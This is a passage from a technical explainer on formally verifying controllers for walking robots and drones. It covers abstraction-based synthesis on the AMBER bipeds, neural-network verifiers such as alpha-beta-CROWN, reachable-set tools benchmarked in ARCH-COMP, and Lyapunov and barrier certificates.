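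The toy loop is small enough to work through by hand. We divide the leans from −1 to 1 into ten boxes of width 0.2 and allow the commands −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

- From the box 0.8 to 1.0, even the strongest correction can lead to a lean of 1.1, which breaks the specification. Cross the box out.
- From the box 0.6 to 0.8, the strongest correction can lead to 0.86, which is in a crossed-out box. Cross it out too.
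- From the box 0.4 to 0.6, it can lead to 0.62, so this box goes as well.
- From the box 0.2 to 0.4, it leads to a lean between 0.14 and 0.38, which is safe. The box stays.

The same happens on the negative side, so the four boxes between −0.4 and 0.4 remain. The winning strategy is a table of commands for these boxes. It is sound, but it excludes the leans between 0.4 and 0.5, which are viable. Smaller boxes would recover more of them but require more computation.

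Making the board is harder than solving the game, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables in the robot's equations (the curse of dimensionality). Belta, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) report in *Formal Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the time needed to solve the game grows only polynomially with the number of boxes, though it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

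### What the synthesised controller did on a robot

Ames and colleagues worked with AMBER 2, a two-legged robot with six motors and 12 state variables. To avoid building boxes in 12 dimensions, they first designed a conventional controller that coordinates the joints so that the hip's forward position determines the posture of the whole body. As long as this controller works, two numbers, the hip's position and speed, describe the robot's state. The only command left to choose is the hip's target speed.

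The specification had seven clauses. The first four required the robot to keep taking steps that each lasted long enough, move forwards, stay upright and not scrape its swinging foot on the ground. The conventional controller and the equations of motion already ensured these. The game only had to enforce the other three, which were to keep the joint torques within limits, keep the joint speeds within limits and keep the foot on the ground flat.

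With 8,211 boxes and 157 possible commands, computing the abstraction took about four hours and solving the game took 4.5 seconds. The resulting controller met every clause of the specification in simulation. In the same simulation, a controller with a constant hip speed, which had already made the physical robot walk, violated the flat-foot clause and briefly exceeded the torque limits.

Two years later, Ames, Tabuada and colleagues (2017) reported a hardware test in *First Steps toward Formal Controller Synthesis for Bipedal Robots with Experimental Implementation*. They repeated the calculation for AMBER 3, a robot about 40% larger, using 7,153 boxes and 152 commands. To their knowledge, this was the first controller of its kind to run on a two-legged robot in any form. The robot walked, and its joints stayed within their torque and speed limits, but its foot did not stay flat. The pressure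 under the foot was where it should be for 84%, 77% and 79% of the time in three trials, compared with 50%, 48% and 79% for the constant-speed controller. Three trials each is a small sample, and the two controllers did equally well in one pair.

Ames and colleagues also ran a slightly different controller on the robot from the one they had proved correct. In the proof, the controller calculates the torques from a model of the robot. On the robot, measurements of position and speed were more reliable than measurements of torque, so they computed the motion in advance and had each joint follow it. They attribute the broken clause to this change, imperfections in the floor, and the pull of the boom that supported the robot. They add that even an exact implementation would lose its formal guarantee on a physical robot, because every model is an approximation.

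The simplifications removed much of what makes walking hard. The boom let AMBER 3 move only in a plane, so it couldn't fall sideways. Its feet had to stay flat, so it had a motor for every way it could move, and Ames and colleagues state that the method doesn't apply to underactuated robots. The model had only one mode and level ground, although uneven ground was the problem that had started the project. Even so, the reduction to two numbers was essential, because dividing all 12 dimensions about as finely would have produced roughly 10²³ boxes.

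### Tabuada's case for synthesis

Tabuada argues in the interview that synthesis has a better chance than verification of scaling up to real systems. Engineers can build controllers in so many ways that no verification technique can handle them all. Synthesis methods can produce only well-structured controllers for which proofs are feasible, though they then miss solutions outside that class. He compares this to construction, where builders accept the limits of brick or timber frames because they know how to make such buildings stand up.

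Tabuada calls the resulting controllers "conservative". His example is a self-driving car whose software has to be a timed automaton. The software could react when a delay exceeds a threshold, but it couldn't base a decision on the average of several delays. He expected researchers to soon find a few synthesis techniques that guarantee the safety of highly autonomous systems, though with conservative controllers like these.

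This has not happened for walking robots. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) states that methods based on simplified models remain difficult to scale to humanoids with many joints, varied commands and complex contacts, and that researchers have increasingly turned to learning for this reason. Seo and colleagues took 15 minutes to train a humanoid to walk, while computing a two-dimensional abstraction for AMBER 3 took three and a half hours. Formal synthesis is still used at a higher level to decide where a robot should go, as with the Go1. Ames now also works on reinforcement learning, with rewards built from functions that engineers use to prove stability.

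The forecast was wrong for legged robots, but the argument behind it may still be right. AMBER's controller could be verified because its designers chose one that reduced 12 numbers to two. Reinforcement learning produces controllers from the huge, unstructured class that Tabuada considered hopeless to verify.

### Why training succeeds where derivation fails

Dynamic programming has to compute an answer for every cell, whereas reinforcement learning only has to do well in the states that the robot visits. Dao and Fern's Go2 policy trained for 1.966 billion steps, so it can have visited at most one in 5 × 10²⁶ of the Go2's 10³⁶ cells. That was enough because most of the cells contain states that a walking robot doesn't enter, such as a trunk spinning in the air with every joint at its limit. A network also gives similar commands in similar states, so what it learns in one state carries over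 to nearby ones.

Randomness helps training algorithms deal with contacts. Suppose a robot must raise its foot 5 cm to clear a step, and it receives a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is 0 at planned heights of both 4 cm and 4.5 cm, so it doesn't indicate that 4.5 cm is better. Training adds random variation when it tries out variants of a command. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the foot clears the step in 16% of attempts at 4 cm and 31% at 4.5 cm. The average reward now rises smoothly with the planned height, so the training algorithm can improve the height through small adjustments.

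In 2021, researchers still found it puzzling that reinforcement learning coped with contacts while classical planning struggled. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) attributes the difference to this kind of randomness. Pang and colleagues supported the explanation by showing that, for simple systems, averaging over random variations is equivalent to replacing the abrupt contact with a smooth formula. Planners that used such a formula could then handle contact-rich tasks too. This suggests that reinforcement learning copes with contact because its randomness has a smoothing effect, and that model-based methods can get the same benefit by smoothing contact directly.

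Smoothing and sampling help to find a controller but not to prove anything about it. A training algorithm can use an average success rate of 31%, but a proof has to deal with the abrupt contact itself. Good results in the visited states also don't show what the policy does in other states. If training covered only leans below 0.3, the toy policy's command at 0.45 is an extrapolation, and a wrong command there leads to an avoidable fall.

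A failed training run does not show whether the reward was badly chosen, the training was too short or no controller can do the job. With most formal synthesis methods, failure to find a controller proves that none exists for the model, and the methods can often show which behaviour of the environment makes the task impossible. *Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018) describes this as one of the main benefits of formal synthesis.

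### Is checking easier than finding?

Many problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. A difficult sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. If controllers were like this, reinforcement learning could find a controller and a verifier could quickly confirm that it meets the specification.

Checking a single recorded walk against the specification takes little computation. Ten seconds at fifty steps per second is 500 states, so checking the height and tilt clauses takes 1,000 comparisons. But verification has to cover every walk the controller can produce.

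In the AMBER 3 abstraction, checking a given controller would be easier than finding one by a factor of 152. To find a controller, the program had to consider 152 commands for each of 7,153 boxes, or about 1.1 million combinations. To check one, it would need to consider only one command for each of the same boxes.

For a humanoid, fixing the policy greatly reduces the number of combinations but still leaves too many. If each of 29 motors has ten possible settings, there are 10²⁹ commands for each of the 10⁷⁰ cells, or 10⁹⁹ combinations. Fixing the policy reduces this to 10⁷⁰. If the policy takes its previous command as an input, however, the state has 29 more dimensions and the grid has 10⁹⁹ cells, which cancels the reduction.

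The complexity theorems are about checking. The cubic equations in Ahmadi's result contain no commands left to choose, and reachability is undecidable even for hybrid automata that run without any control. So having a finished controller doesn't make checking it easy in the general case.

Unlike a grid, a verifier can ignore states that the closed loop never enters and can process a whole set of states at once. A box in 70 dimensions contains infinitely many states, but 140 numbers describe it, a lower and an upper limit for each dimension. The one-line proof for the first toy loop covered every lean between −1 and 1 in this way. Methods that process sets don't need an exponential amount of computation at every step, but the sets they compute are usually over-approximations, and the excess can grow until it includes states in which the robot has fallen.

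## Can one compute everything the policy and the robot might do?

At every step, a method that processes sets must bound both the commands that the policy can output across a set of states and the states that can follow from those commands. Researchers learned to bound the commands, which involves only the network, before they combined this with bounding the states.

### The first proofs about trained networks

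In 2009, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella showed how to prove limits on the output of a trained network with one hidden layer. Its units computed smooth curves such as the hyperbolic tangent. In Muehlhauser's interview *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Tacchella explains that a logic containing such functions is undecidable. He and Pulina therefore worked with an over-approximation, in a loop known as *abstraction and refinement*:

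1. Replace the network with a simpler function that maps each range of inputs to a range containing every output the network can give.
2. Have a solver check whether these output ranges stay within the required limits. If they do, so do the network's outputs, and the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, the solver returns a range of inputs for which the simpler function breaks the limits. Run the real network on inputs from this range.
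4. If one of them breaks the limits, the network is faulty. If none does, treat the counterexample as spurious, make the simpler function more precise and return to step 2.

The loop may never end, because each refinement can lead to another spurious counterexample. Tacchella says a reasonable number of refinements was often enough in practice. He and Pulina also used the counterexamples to retrain faulty networks.

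In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for neural networks built from *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which compute ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so once a solver has fixed which side every unit's input is on, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations that standard algorithms solve quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of sides, so Reluplex delays fixing the sides as long as possible.

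Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that compute which way an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The Reluplex paper also proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A set of test problems in the competition shows why by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a yes-or-no variable, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of the network computes whether the puzzle's conditions are met. The other half gives a positive output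 unless every input is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out answers like "half yes". An input solves the puzzle if the first half shows that the conditions are met and the second half outputs zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Like Ahmadi's theorem about stability, this result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

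### Bounding the output of a network

Most current verifiers start with bounds that are cheap to compute and do more work only where those bounds are too loose. The simplest kind is an interval. Take a network with one input and two units,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where x lies between −1 and 1. This is the same as |x|, so y really lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives each unit a range from 0 to 1 and adds them, so y appears to lie between 0 and 2. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

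*Linear bounds* avoid this by recording how each unit depends on the input. Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. Over that range, the ReLU's graph lies on or below the line joining its two ends, u·(z − l)/(u − l), and on or above the line α·z for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, the upper lines for the two units are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1 because x cancels. If both units use the same α, the lower lines add up to 0, so the linear bounds give the true range.

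They don't always work this well. The output of

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Intervals place it between −1 and 1. The best linear upper bound uses α = 0.25 for the second unit, which gives (1 + x)/2 − 0.5·(x − 0.5) = 0.75. That is an improvement on 1, but it isn't enough to prove that y stays below 0.6, although it does.

In a larger network, the verifier works back from the output, replacing each unit with its lines, until it has one linear function of the inputs that lies below the output and one that lies above it. A linear function over a box is always lowest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one, so the verifier can find the lowest value immediately. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that the method works for any function built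 from simple operations. A verifier can therefore apply it to a formula that contains both the policy and the robot's equations of motion. The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier they describe, refers to the adjustable slopes, which the program tunes to tighten the bounds.

### Splitting the problem

When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier divides the problem into smaller ones. Splitting the last example at x = 0 is enough to prove that y stays below 0.6. For x between −1 and 0, both units output zero, so y is 0. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs x and needs no approximation. With α = 0.5 for the second unit, the upper bound is x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is exact. In the first example, the same split makes even plain intervals exact, because one of the two units is zero throughout each half.

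*Branch and bound* repeats this step. The verifier computes bounds for a piece of the problem and discards the piece if they prove the property there. Otherwise it looks for a real counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the piece in two. This is abstraction and refinement with extra precision only where it is needed. Verifiers can split the range of an input, or they can split a ReLU unit into two cases, on and off. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to the numbers used to include the second kind of split in the linear bounds. Li and colleagues report that a graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

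Halving the range of every input once turns one box into 2^d boxes, where d is the number of inputs. That is 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, 4,096 for 12 inputs and about 10²¹ for a humanoid's 70 state variables. Halving every range a second time squares the number. Splitting on whether each ReLU is active or inactive is no better in the worst case, since a network with 384 ReLUs, the size of the Go2 policy, has 2³⁸⁴ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵.

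Verifiers usually need far fewer splits than this, because they choose the splits that seem likely to improve the bounds most, and because a ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero throughout the box needs no split. Most units stay on one side in a small box but many can switch in a large one, so the same network may be easy to verify near one state and intractable over a wide range of states. The difficulty also depends on the network's weights. Relusplitter, a program that supplied some of the competition's problems, makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that more of its units can switch, without changing the function it computes.

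### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, with time limits averaging a little over two minutes per problem. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which once took days, now have a limit of 116 seconds each.

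Alpha-beta-CROWN scored high enough that it must have solved problems in every set, including one about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The Go2 policy has about 40,000 parameters, so its size alone does not rule out verification.

These figures are less encouraging for robots than they look, because most of the problems cover only a small region around one input, while a robot's policy has to work across a wide range of postures and speeds. One set, for example, considers a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Cersyve, a set of 12 problems about safety certificates for controllers, is unusual, according to its contributors, because it covers a system's entire state space, but its systems have between two and six state variables.

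Small regions can also be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them easy to verify and checked 10,000 images on each. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks.

### Following the loop step by step

A program verifies the closed loop by computing its *reachable set*, all the states the loop can enter from the starting set. The program bounds the policy's commands over the starting set, uses the robot's equations to bound the states that can follow, and repeats the calculation from those states. If none of the resulting sets contains a forbidden state, no run breaks the specification before the last computed step, which is the *horizon* of the proof.

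The toy loop with next x = x + u and u = −0.5x shows how this can go wrong. In the earlier false alarm, the verifier kept the ranges of x and u but not how u depends on x, so it put the next lean between −1.5 and 1.5. Each further step multiplies the range by 1.5. After ten steps, the verifier's bound on the lean is about 58, while the largest possible lean is about 0.001. Manganaris and colleagues report that early closed-loop tools, which bounded the network first and then passed the result to a separate program for the robot's equations, often had large over-approximation errors.

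Keeping every state as a function of the starting state avoids this problem. The first step gives x₁ = x₀ − 0.5x₀ = 0.5x₀, the second gives x₂ = 0.25x₀, and the tenth gives x₁₀ ≈ 0.001x₀, which is correct. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines the two approaches in a verifier called CLIPPER. It first computes a plain box for each step, which is fast. If the box at some step is too large to prove the specification, it carries linear bounds through all the steps from the starting state.

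Boxes also overestimate sets that rotate. Suppose a robot has two state variables, and each step rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. If the verifier keeps only the box, the next rotation enlarges it by the same factor. After eight steps, the real set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. Akinwande and colleagues think it explains why CLIPPER is slower than CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, on vehicles that steer. CORA uses zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that can rotate with the set.

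### Why the error comes back

Tracking the dependence works perfectly in the toy loop because everything in it is linear. A robot's policy is nonlinear, and so are its equations, which contain sines, cosines and products of velocities. Wherever a function curves, there is a gap between the lines that bound it above and below, and the computed set includes every state in that gap, even those the robot cannot reach.

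The gap also depends on the size of the set. For a smooth curve, doubling the width of the range makes the gap about four times as large. To see the effect, suppose that the real lean still halves at each step, but that the gap adds r² to a computed range of −r to r. The rule for the computed range is then

next r = 0.5r + r².

Starting from r = 0.4, the values are 0.36, 0.31 and 0.25, and they keep shrinking towards zero. Starting from r = 0.6, they are 0.66, 0.77, 0.97 and 1.42, so the verifier reports a possible fall at the fourth step even though every real run is settling down. Splitting the starting range into two halves, each extending 0.3 on either side of its centre, solves the problem because both halves then shrink. In a system with many state variables, the verifier may have to split along many of them, and the number of boxes again grows exponentially.

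Contact is harder to handle than curvature because it makes the equations jump. Suppose a foot is coming down at 0.5 m/s and the computed set contains heights up to 1 cm above or below the expected one. The foot may then land at any time in a 0.04-second window, which is two steps of a policy that runs fifty times a second. During that window, the set includes states where the foot is still moving at 0.5 m/s and states where it has stopped. A single box around both also includes every speed in between and impossible states, such as a foot that is on the ground and still moving down.

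A verifier can avoid this by following "landed" and "not yet landed" as separate cases, each with its own equations, but the cases multiply. If each of ten landings can happen at either of two steps, the verifier must follow 1,024 sequences, before any further splitting to handle curvature.

### How far closed-loop proofs have reached

The quadrotor, a drone with 12 state variables, has been the standard hard test case for closed-loop verification tools. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) computed its reachable sets for 15 steps in 1,054 seconds. Polar and Verisig 2.0, two leading tools of the time, completed only two steps with conventional networks within a two-hour limit.

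Tian and colleagues achieved this by changing the policy. They divided the state space into regions and trained a network that gives each region its own linear formula for the commands. After training, the verifier uses only the formulas, so it doesn't have to approximate the network. For the quadrotor, a single region was enough to reach the required reward, so the policy in this proof was one linear formula per command, which is far simpler than a typical learned policy.

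In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) brought the verifier into training. Their model of the vehicle is itself a ReLU network, so running the policy and the model in turn for K steps is the same as running one very deep network, and alpha-beta-CROWN can bound its output directly. Training starts with a small K and raises it in stages. At each stage, the algorithm adjusts the policy to earn reward and keep the computed bounds away from unsafe states. It keeps a list of starting regions where the policy has failed or nearly failed, so that progress at later steps doesn't undo safety at earlier ones. If no single policy can be verified for every starting state, the method trains several and uses each from the starting states for which it has been verified.

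Wu and colleagues tested the method on two driving tasks and three drone tasks with obstacles. It verified safety for up to ten times as many steps as the best earlier methods, and the policies still earned high rewards. The proofs apply to the network that stands in for the vehicle, so whether they hold for the vehicle itself depends on how accurately the network models it.

The ARCH-COMP competition has compared tools for closed loops with neural controllers every year since 2019. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The table shows how many seconds three of them needed to prove the specification. A dash means the tool reported no proof for the full starting set. The fourth tool, immrax, analysed a different version of the benchmarks, in which the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

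| Benchmark | State dimension | Horizon | Commands | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | 20 | – | 67 | 825 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 412 | 135 | – |
| Navigation, training on sets | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
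| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | – | – | – |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | – | – | – |

The quadrotor result is a clear advance on 2023. The policy is now an ordinary network with three layers of 64 units, and CORA proves in 33 seconds that the drone reaches the right altitude within five seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

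Even the full starting set is less demanding than a 12-dimensional set could be, because only six of the state variables vary. The drone's position and velocity can each vary by 0.4 in either direction along every axis, but it always starts level and without rotation. In a walking robot that has just been pushed, every state variable can vary.

The cart with a pole is closer to walking in that its controller gives a command every 0.02 seconds, like the Go2 policy, so ten seconds take 500 commands. Although the system has only four state variables, CORA produced the only proof, and it needed the starting set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent commands cause the difficulty, since each one adds some over-approximation. The docking problem also has four state variables, and its equations of motion are linear, but nobody has solved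 it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its specification, a speed limit that depends on distance and involves squares and square roots.

How a controller was trained can affect computation time as much as the dimension does. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single states, which encourages the network to respond similarly throughout each set. CORA took 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

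A small change to the model can also decide whether a proof succeeds. Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on discrete-time versions of these benchmarks. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold, more than any other tool, and was up to 1,000 times faster than its closest predecessors. But no tool could handle the discrete-time quadrotor, even though CORA verifies the continuous version in half a minute. The two versions are different systems, because using time steps of a tenth of a second changes how the closed loop behaves.

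Some methods reduce the computation needed. CLIPPER can split the set partway through a run, where the bounds have become loose, as well as at the start. With the same number of pieces, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in two tests. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes sets forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, so neither calculation has to cover the whole run.

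None of the competition's benchmarks is close to a walking robot. Their networks have up to a thousand units, which would be enough for the Go2 policy's 384, but the difficulty lies in the rest of the loop. Ten seconds of walking involve 500 commands, 48 state variables (including the previous command), and dozens of footfalls. The benchmarks that reach 500 commands have only four state variables, those that reach 12 state variables have only 50 commands, and none includes a contact. The set of solved problems barely changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became much faster on several benchmarks.

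### After the last step

A proof with a five-second horizon implies nothing about the sixth second. In the version of the toy loop where the policy is too weak, the lean grows by a tenth at each step, so next x = 1.1x. If the lean starts between −0.3 and 0.3, it stays within its limit of 1 for 12 steps, and a verifier can prove this without any error. At the 13th step, a body that started at 0.3 falls. A longer horizon would reveal this failure, but no finite horizon would reveal every failure of this kind, because the lean could grow more slowly or start in a smaller range.

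The proof also covers only the disturbances included in the model. The unicycle benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a simple model of a car, allows an acceleration error of at most 0.0001, which is tiny compared with the effect of a push. Larger disturbances enlarge the computed set at every step and so shorten the horizon that a tool can reach.

Reachable sets can sometimes give a proof for all time. If the set at some later step fits entirely inside the starting set, everything that was true of the first stretch is true of every stretch after it. The set is then an invariant, as in the one-line proof for the toy loop with u = −0.5x, where a single step is enough. The quadrotor's proof cannot be extended this way, because the drone starts near an altitude of 0 and ends near 1. A walking robot repeats its posture with every stride, so the idea could work in principle if the model leaves out the robot's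 position in the room. But the computed set, including the over-approximation built up during the stride, would have to fit back inside the starting set in every remaining dimension. If it were too wide in just one, the argument would fail, even if the robot would never fall.

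## Can a certificate prove stability or safety for all time?

A proof by reachable sets usually holds only up to a finite time horizon. A *certificate* can cover all time. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, such that one step from any state in a region changes the number in a favourable direction and ends in the same region. Proving this for a single step from every state in the region also proves it for all later steps, because each step starts where the previous one ended, inside the region.

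### The conditions and why they work

A *Lyapunov function*, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, proves that the closed loop settles at a target state, such as standing upright. Let 0 be the target and let F(x) be the state one step after x, with the policy in control. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give conditions for a function V that amount to the following in discrete time:

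- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region.
- V(F(x)) < V(x) at every state in the region except 0.
- The region is bounded and consists of all states where V is at most some level c.

V acts as a measure of distance from the target. It falls at every step and can't go below zero. If V and F are continuous, V also can't level off above zero, the way the sequence 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, ... levels off at 0.5. Among all the states where V is between 0.5 and c, there is one where the drop is smallest, and that drop is more than zero. While V is in this range, it loses at least that much at each step, so it must eventually go below 0.5. The same argument works for any other positive number, so V approaches zero and the state approaches the target.

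In the toy loop with next x = 0.5x, the function V = x² is a certificate. The next value of V is 0.25x², so V decreases by 0.75x² at every step, which proves stability for all future time. With the policy that is too weak, where next x = 1.1x, the next value of V is 1.21x², so V increases at the first step, although the body takes 13 steps to fall.

The third condition matters when the motors are limited. In the harder version of the toy loop, next x = 1.2x + u, with u limited to between −0.1 and 0.1. The policy is u = −0.7x, cut off at those limits. A lean of 0.4 becomes 0.38, so V = x² falls. A lean of 0.6 becomes 0.62, so V rises. V falls for every lean between −0.5 and 0.5 except 0, so any level c below 0.25 gives a valid region. Every state in such a region belongs to the *region of attraction*, the states from which the closed loop returns to its target. Here the certified region can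 extend arbitrarily close to a lean of 0.5, which is also the edge of the viable states.

A *barrier certificate* proves safety instead. It is a function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≥ 0, B(F(x)) ≥ 0 too.

The states where B is at least zero form an invariant. Every run starts among them, no step leaves them and none of them is unsafe. For the toy loop, B = 1 − x² works even if the policy does nothing and the lean never changes. That policy has no Lyapunov function, because the body never returns upright. A Lyapunov function proves convergence, and it also proves safety if no state in its region is unsafe. Engineers also use barrier functions in safety filters, which correct a policy's commands while the robot runs.

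For continuous-time models, the rate of change of V or B replaces the change over one step. Checking that B is rising wherever it equals zero is then enough, because B must pass through zero to become negative. In discrete time, a step can jump across the boundary, so the check has to cover every state where B is at least zero.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

Somebody still has to find V. Mathematicians have proved that a Lyapunov function exists for every system with certain kinds of stability, but the proofs don't provide a practical way to construct one. Even simple systems can defeat the obvious choices. The two equations

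rate of change of x = −x + xy, rate of change of y = −y

describe a system that settles at zero from every starting point, yet no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it everywhere.

Many researchers therefore train a neural network to be the certificate. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, do this for continuous-time systems in a repeating cycle:

1. Pick sample states from the region.
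2. Train the network V with a penalty for each sample where V is not positive or is not falling.
3. Have a verifier search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
4. If it finds any, add them to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that there are none, V is a certificate.

This cycle is called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. Training in step 2 can use any shortcut, because only the verifier in step 3 has to be sound. The cycle may run forever, and failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that the system is unstable.

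A network that passes at every sample is still only a candidate certificate, because it may fail at states that weren't sampled. In the toy loop with limited motors, if the region extended to 0.501 on each side instead of stopping short of 0.5, V = x² would fail on about 0.2% of the region. A thousand random samples would all miss those states about 14% of the time. The problem gets worse in higher dimensions. If the violating states fill a box a tenth as wide as the region along each of eight dimensions, only about one random sample in a hundred million will land in it.

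Yarbrough and colleagues timed three verifiers on candidate certificates from different points in training. One of their systems is a two-link robot arm controlled by a neural network. An early candidate for its certificate violated the conditions in 545 places, and all three verifiers found a first violation in under three seconds. A later candidate violated them in one place. Hyperlyve found that violation in 13 seconds and Alpha-beta-CROWN found it in 53 minutes, but Vibecheck hadn't found it after an hour.

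Hyperlyve is fast here because V is a ReLU network, so its surface is flat wherever the same units are active. Hyperlyve lists these flat pieces and checks each one separately. A flat piece is lowest at a corner, so Hyperlyve only has to check positivity at the corners. V's slope is constant within each piece, so the only remaining nonlinearity is in the robot's equations, including its policy, and Hyperlyve handles that with branch and bound. It checks all 3,010 pieces of the arm's 42-unit certificate in 143 seconds. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each timed out after an hour when trying to verify the same certificate all at once.

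This doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. Yarbrough and colleagues show that deciding whether a ReLU network is positive everywhere except at the target is as hard in the worst case as ruling out counterexamples in a ReLU network. The number of flat pieces can also grow very large. A network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units had 6.4 million, though Hyperlyve listed them all in under 16 minutes.

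### Trouble at the target

Verification is hardest near the state the robot is supposed to reach. V has to fall at every state except this target, where it stays at zero. In the toy loop, V falls by 0.75 when the lean is 1, by 0.0075 when it is 0.1, and by less than a millionth when it is 0.001. Close enough to the target, any fixed error in the verifier's bounds is larger than the fall it has to detect. Splitting the region into smaller boxes doesn't help, because one box always contains the target, where V doesn't change, so the verifier can't prove that V falls throughout that box.

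The usual solution is to leave a small hole around the target. Yarbrough and colleagues use a hole with a radius of 10⁻⁶, and they give radii of about 10⁻⁴ for the tool FOSSIL and 10⁻² for LyZNet. With a hole, the certificate proves that the robot gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it settles there.

This is often good enough for a robot that has to balance, and it is the most that can be guaranteed when disturbances never stop. Suppose small pushes change the lean in the first toy loop by up to 0.05 at every step, so that next x = 0.5x + d. V = x² is then certain to fall only while the lean is larger than 0.1. Within that range, a push can raise V again but can't move the lean beyond 0.1. The body therefore ends up within 0.1 of upright and keeps wobbling there.

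A hole becomes a problem when somebody reports the result as full stability. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier methods on 51 systems. The methods produced certificates for 19 of the systems under their own conditions, which allowed holes or small numerical tolerances. Only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions.

### Training the policy and the certificate together

If the policy isn't finished, training can adjust both the policy and the certificate, so it can change the robot's behaviour wherever the proof fails.

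Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues took this approach in 2024, using smooth certificates and checking them with alpha-beta-CROWN. In 2025, Haoyu Li, Xiangru Zhong and colleagues added a first stage that uses Zubov's equation to estimate the region of attraction. The equation's solution is a Lyapunov function that is 0 at the target and rises to 1 at the edge of the region, so training can aim for the whole region instead of a small part around the target. In tests by Yarbrough and colleagues, the two stages together took about ten minutes on a pendulum with a neural controller. On the two-link arm, the method certified only a tiny region in two runs and nothing in the others.

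*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) restricts the networks so that they are easier to check. Between any two inputs, the output of a *Lipschitz* network changes by at most a known number γ times the distance between them. Evaluating the network at the centre of a box therefore bounds its output throughout the box. For example, if γ is 1, V is 0.2 at the centre and no corner is more than 0.05 away, then V is at least 0.15 everywhere in the box.

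Wei and colleagues also derive limits on the networks' curvature, which give tighter bounds. In the worst case, bounds based on steepness alone need a number of boxes that grows like (1/δ)ⁿ, where n is the state dimension and δ is the required accuracy. Using the curvature limits reduces this to (1/δ)^(n/2). With eight dimensions and an accuracy of 0.001, the factor falls from 10²⁴ to 10¹². The growth is still exponential in the dimension, but some otherwise impossible problems become feasible.

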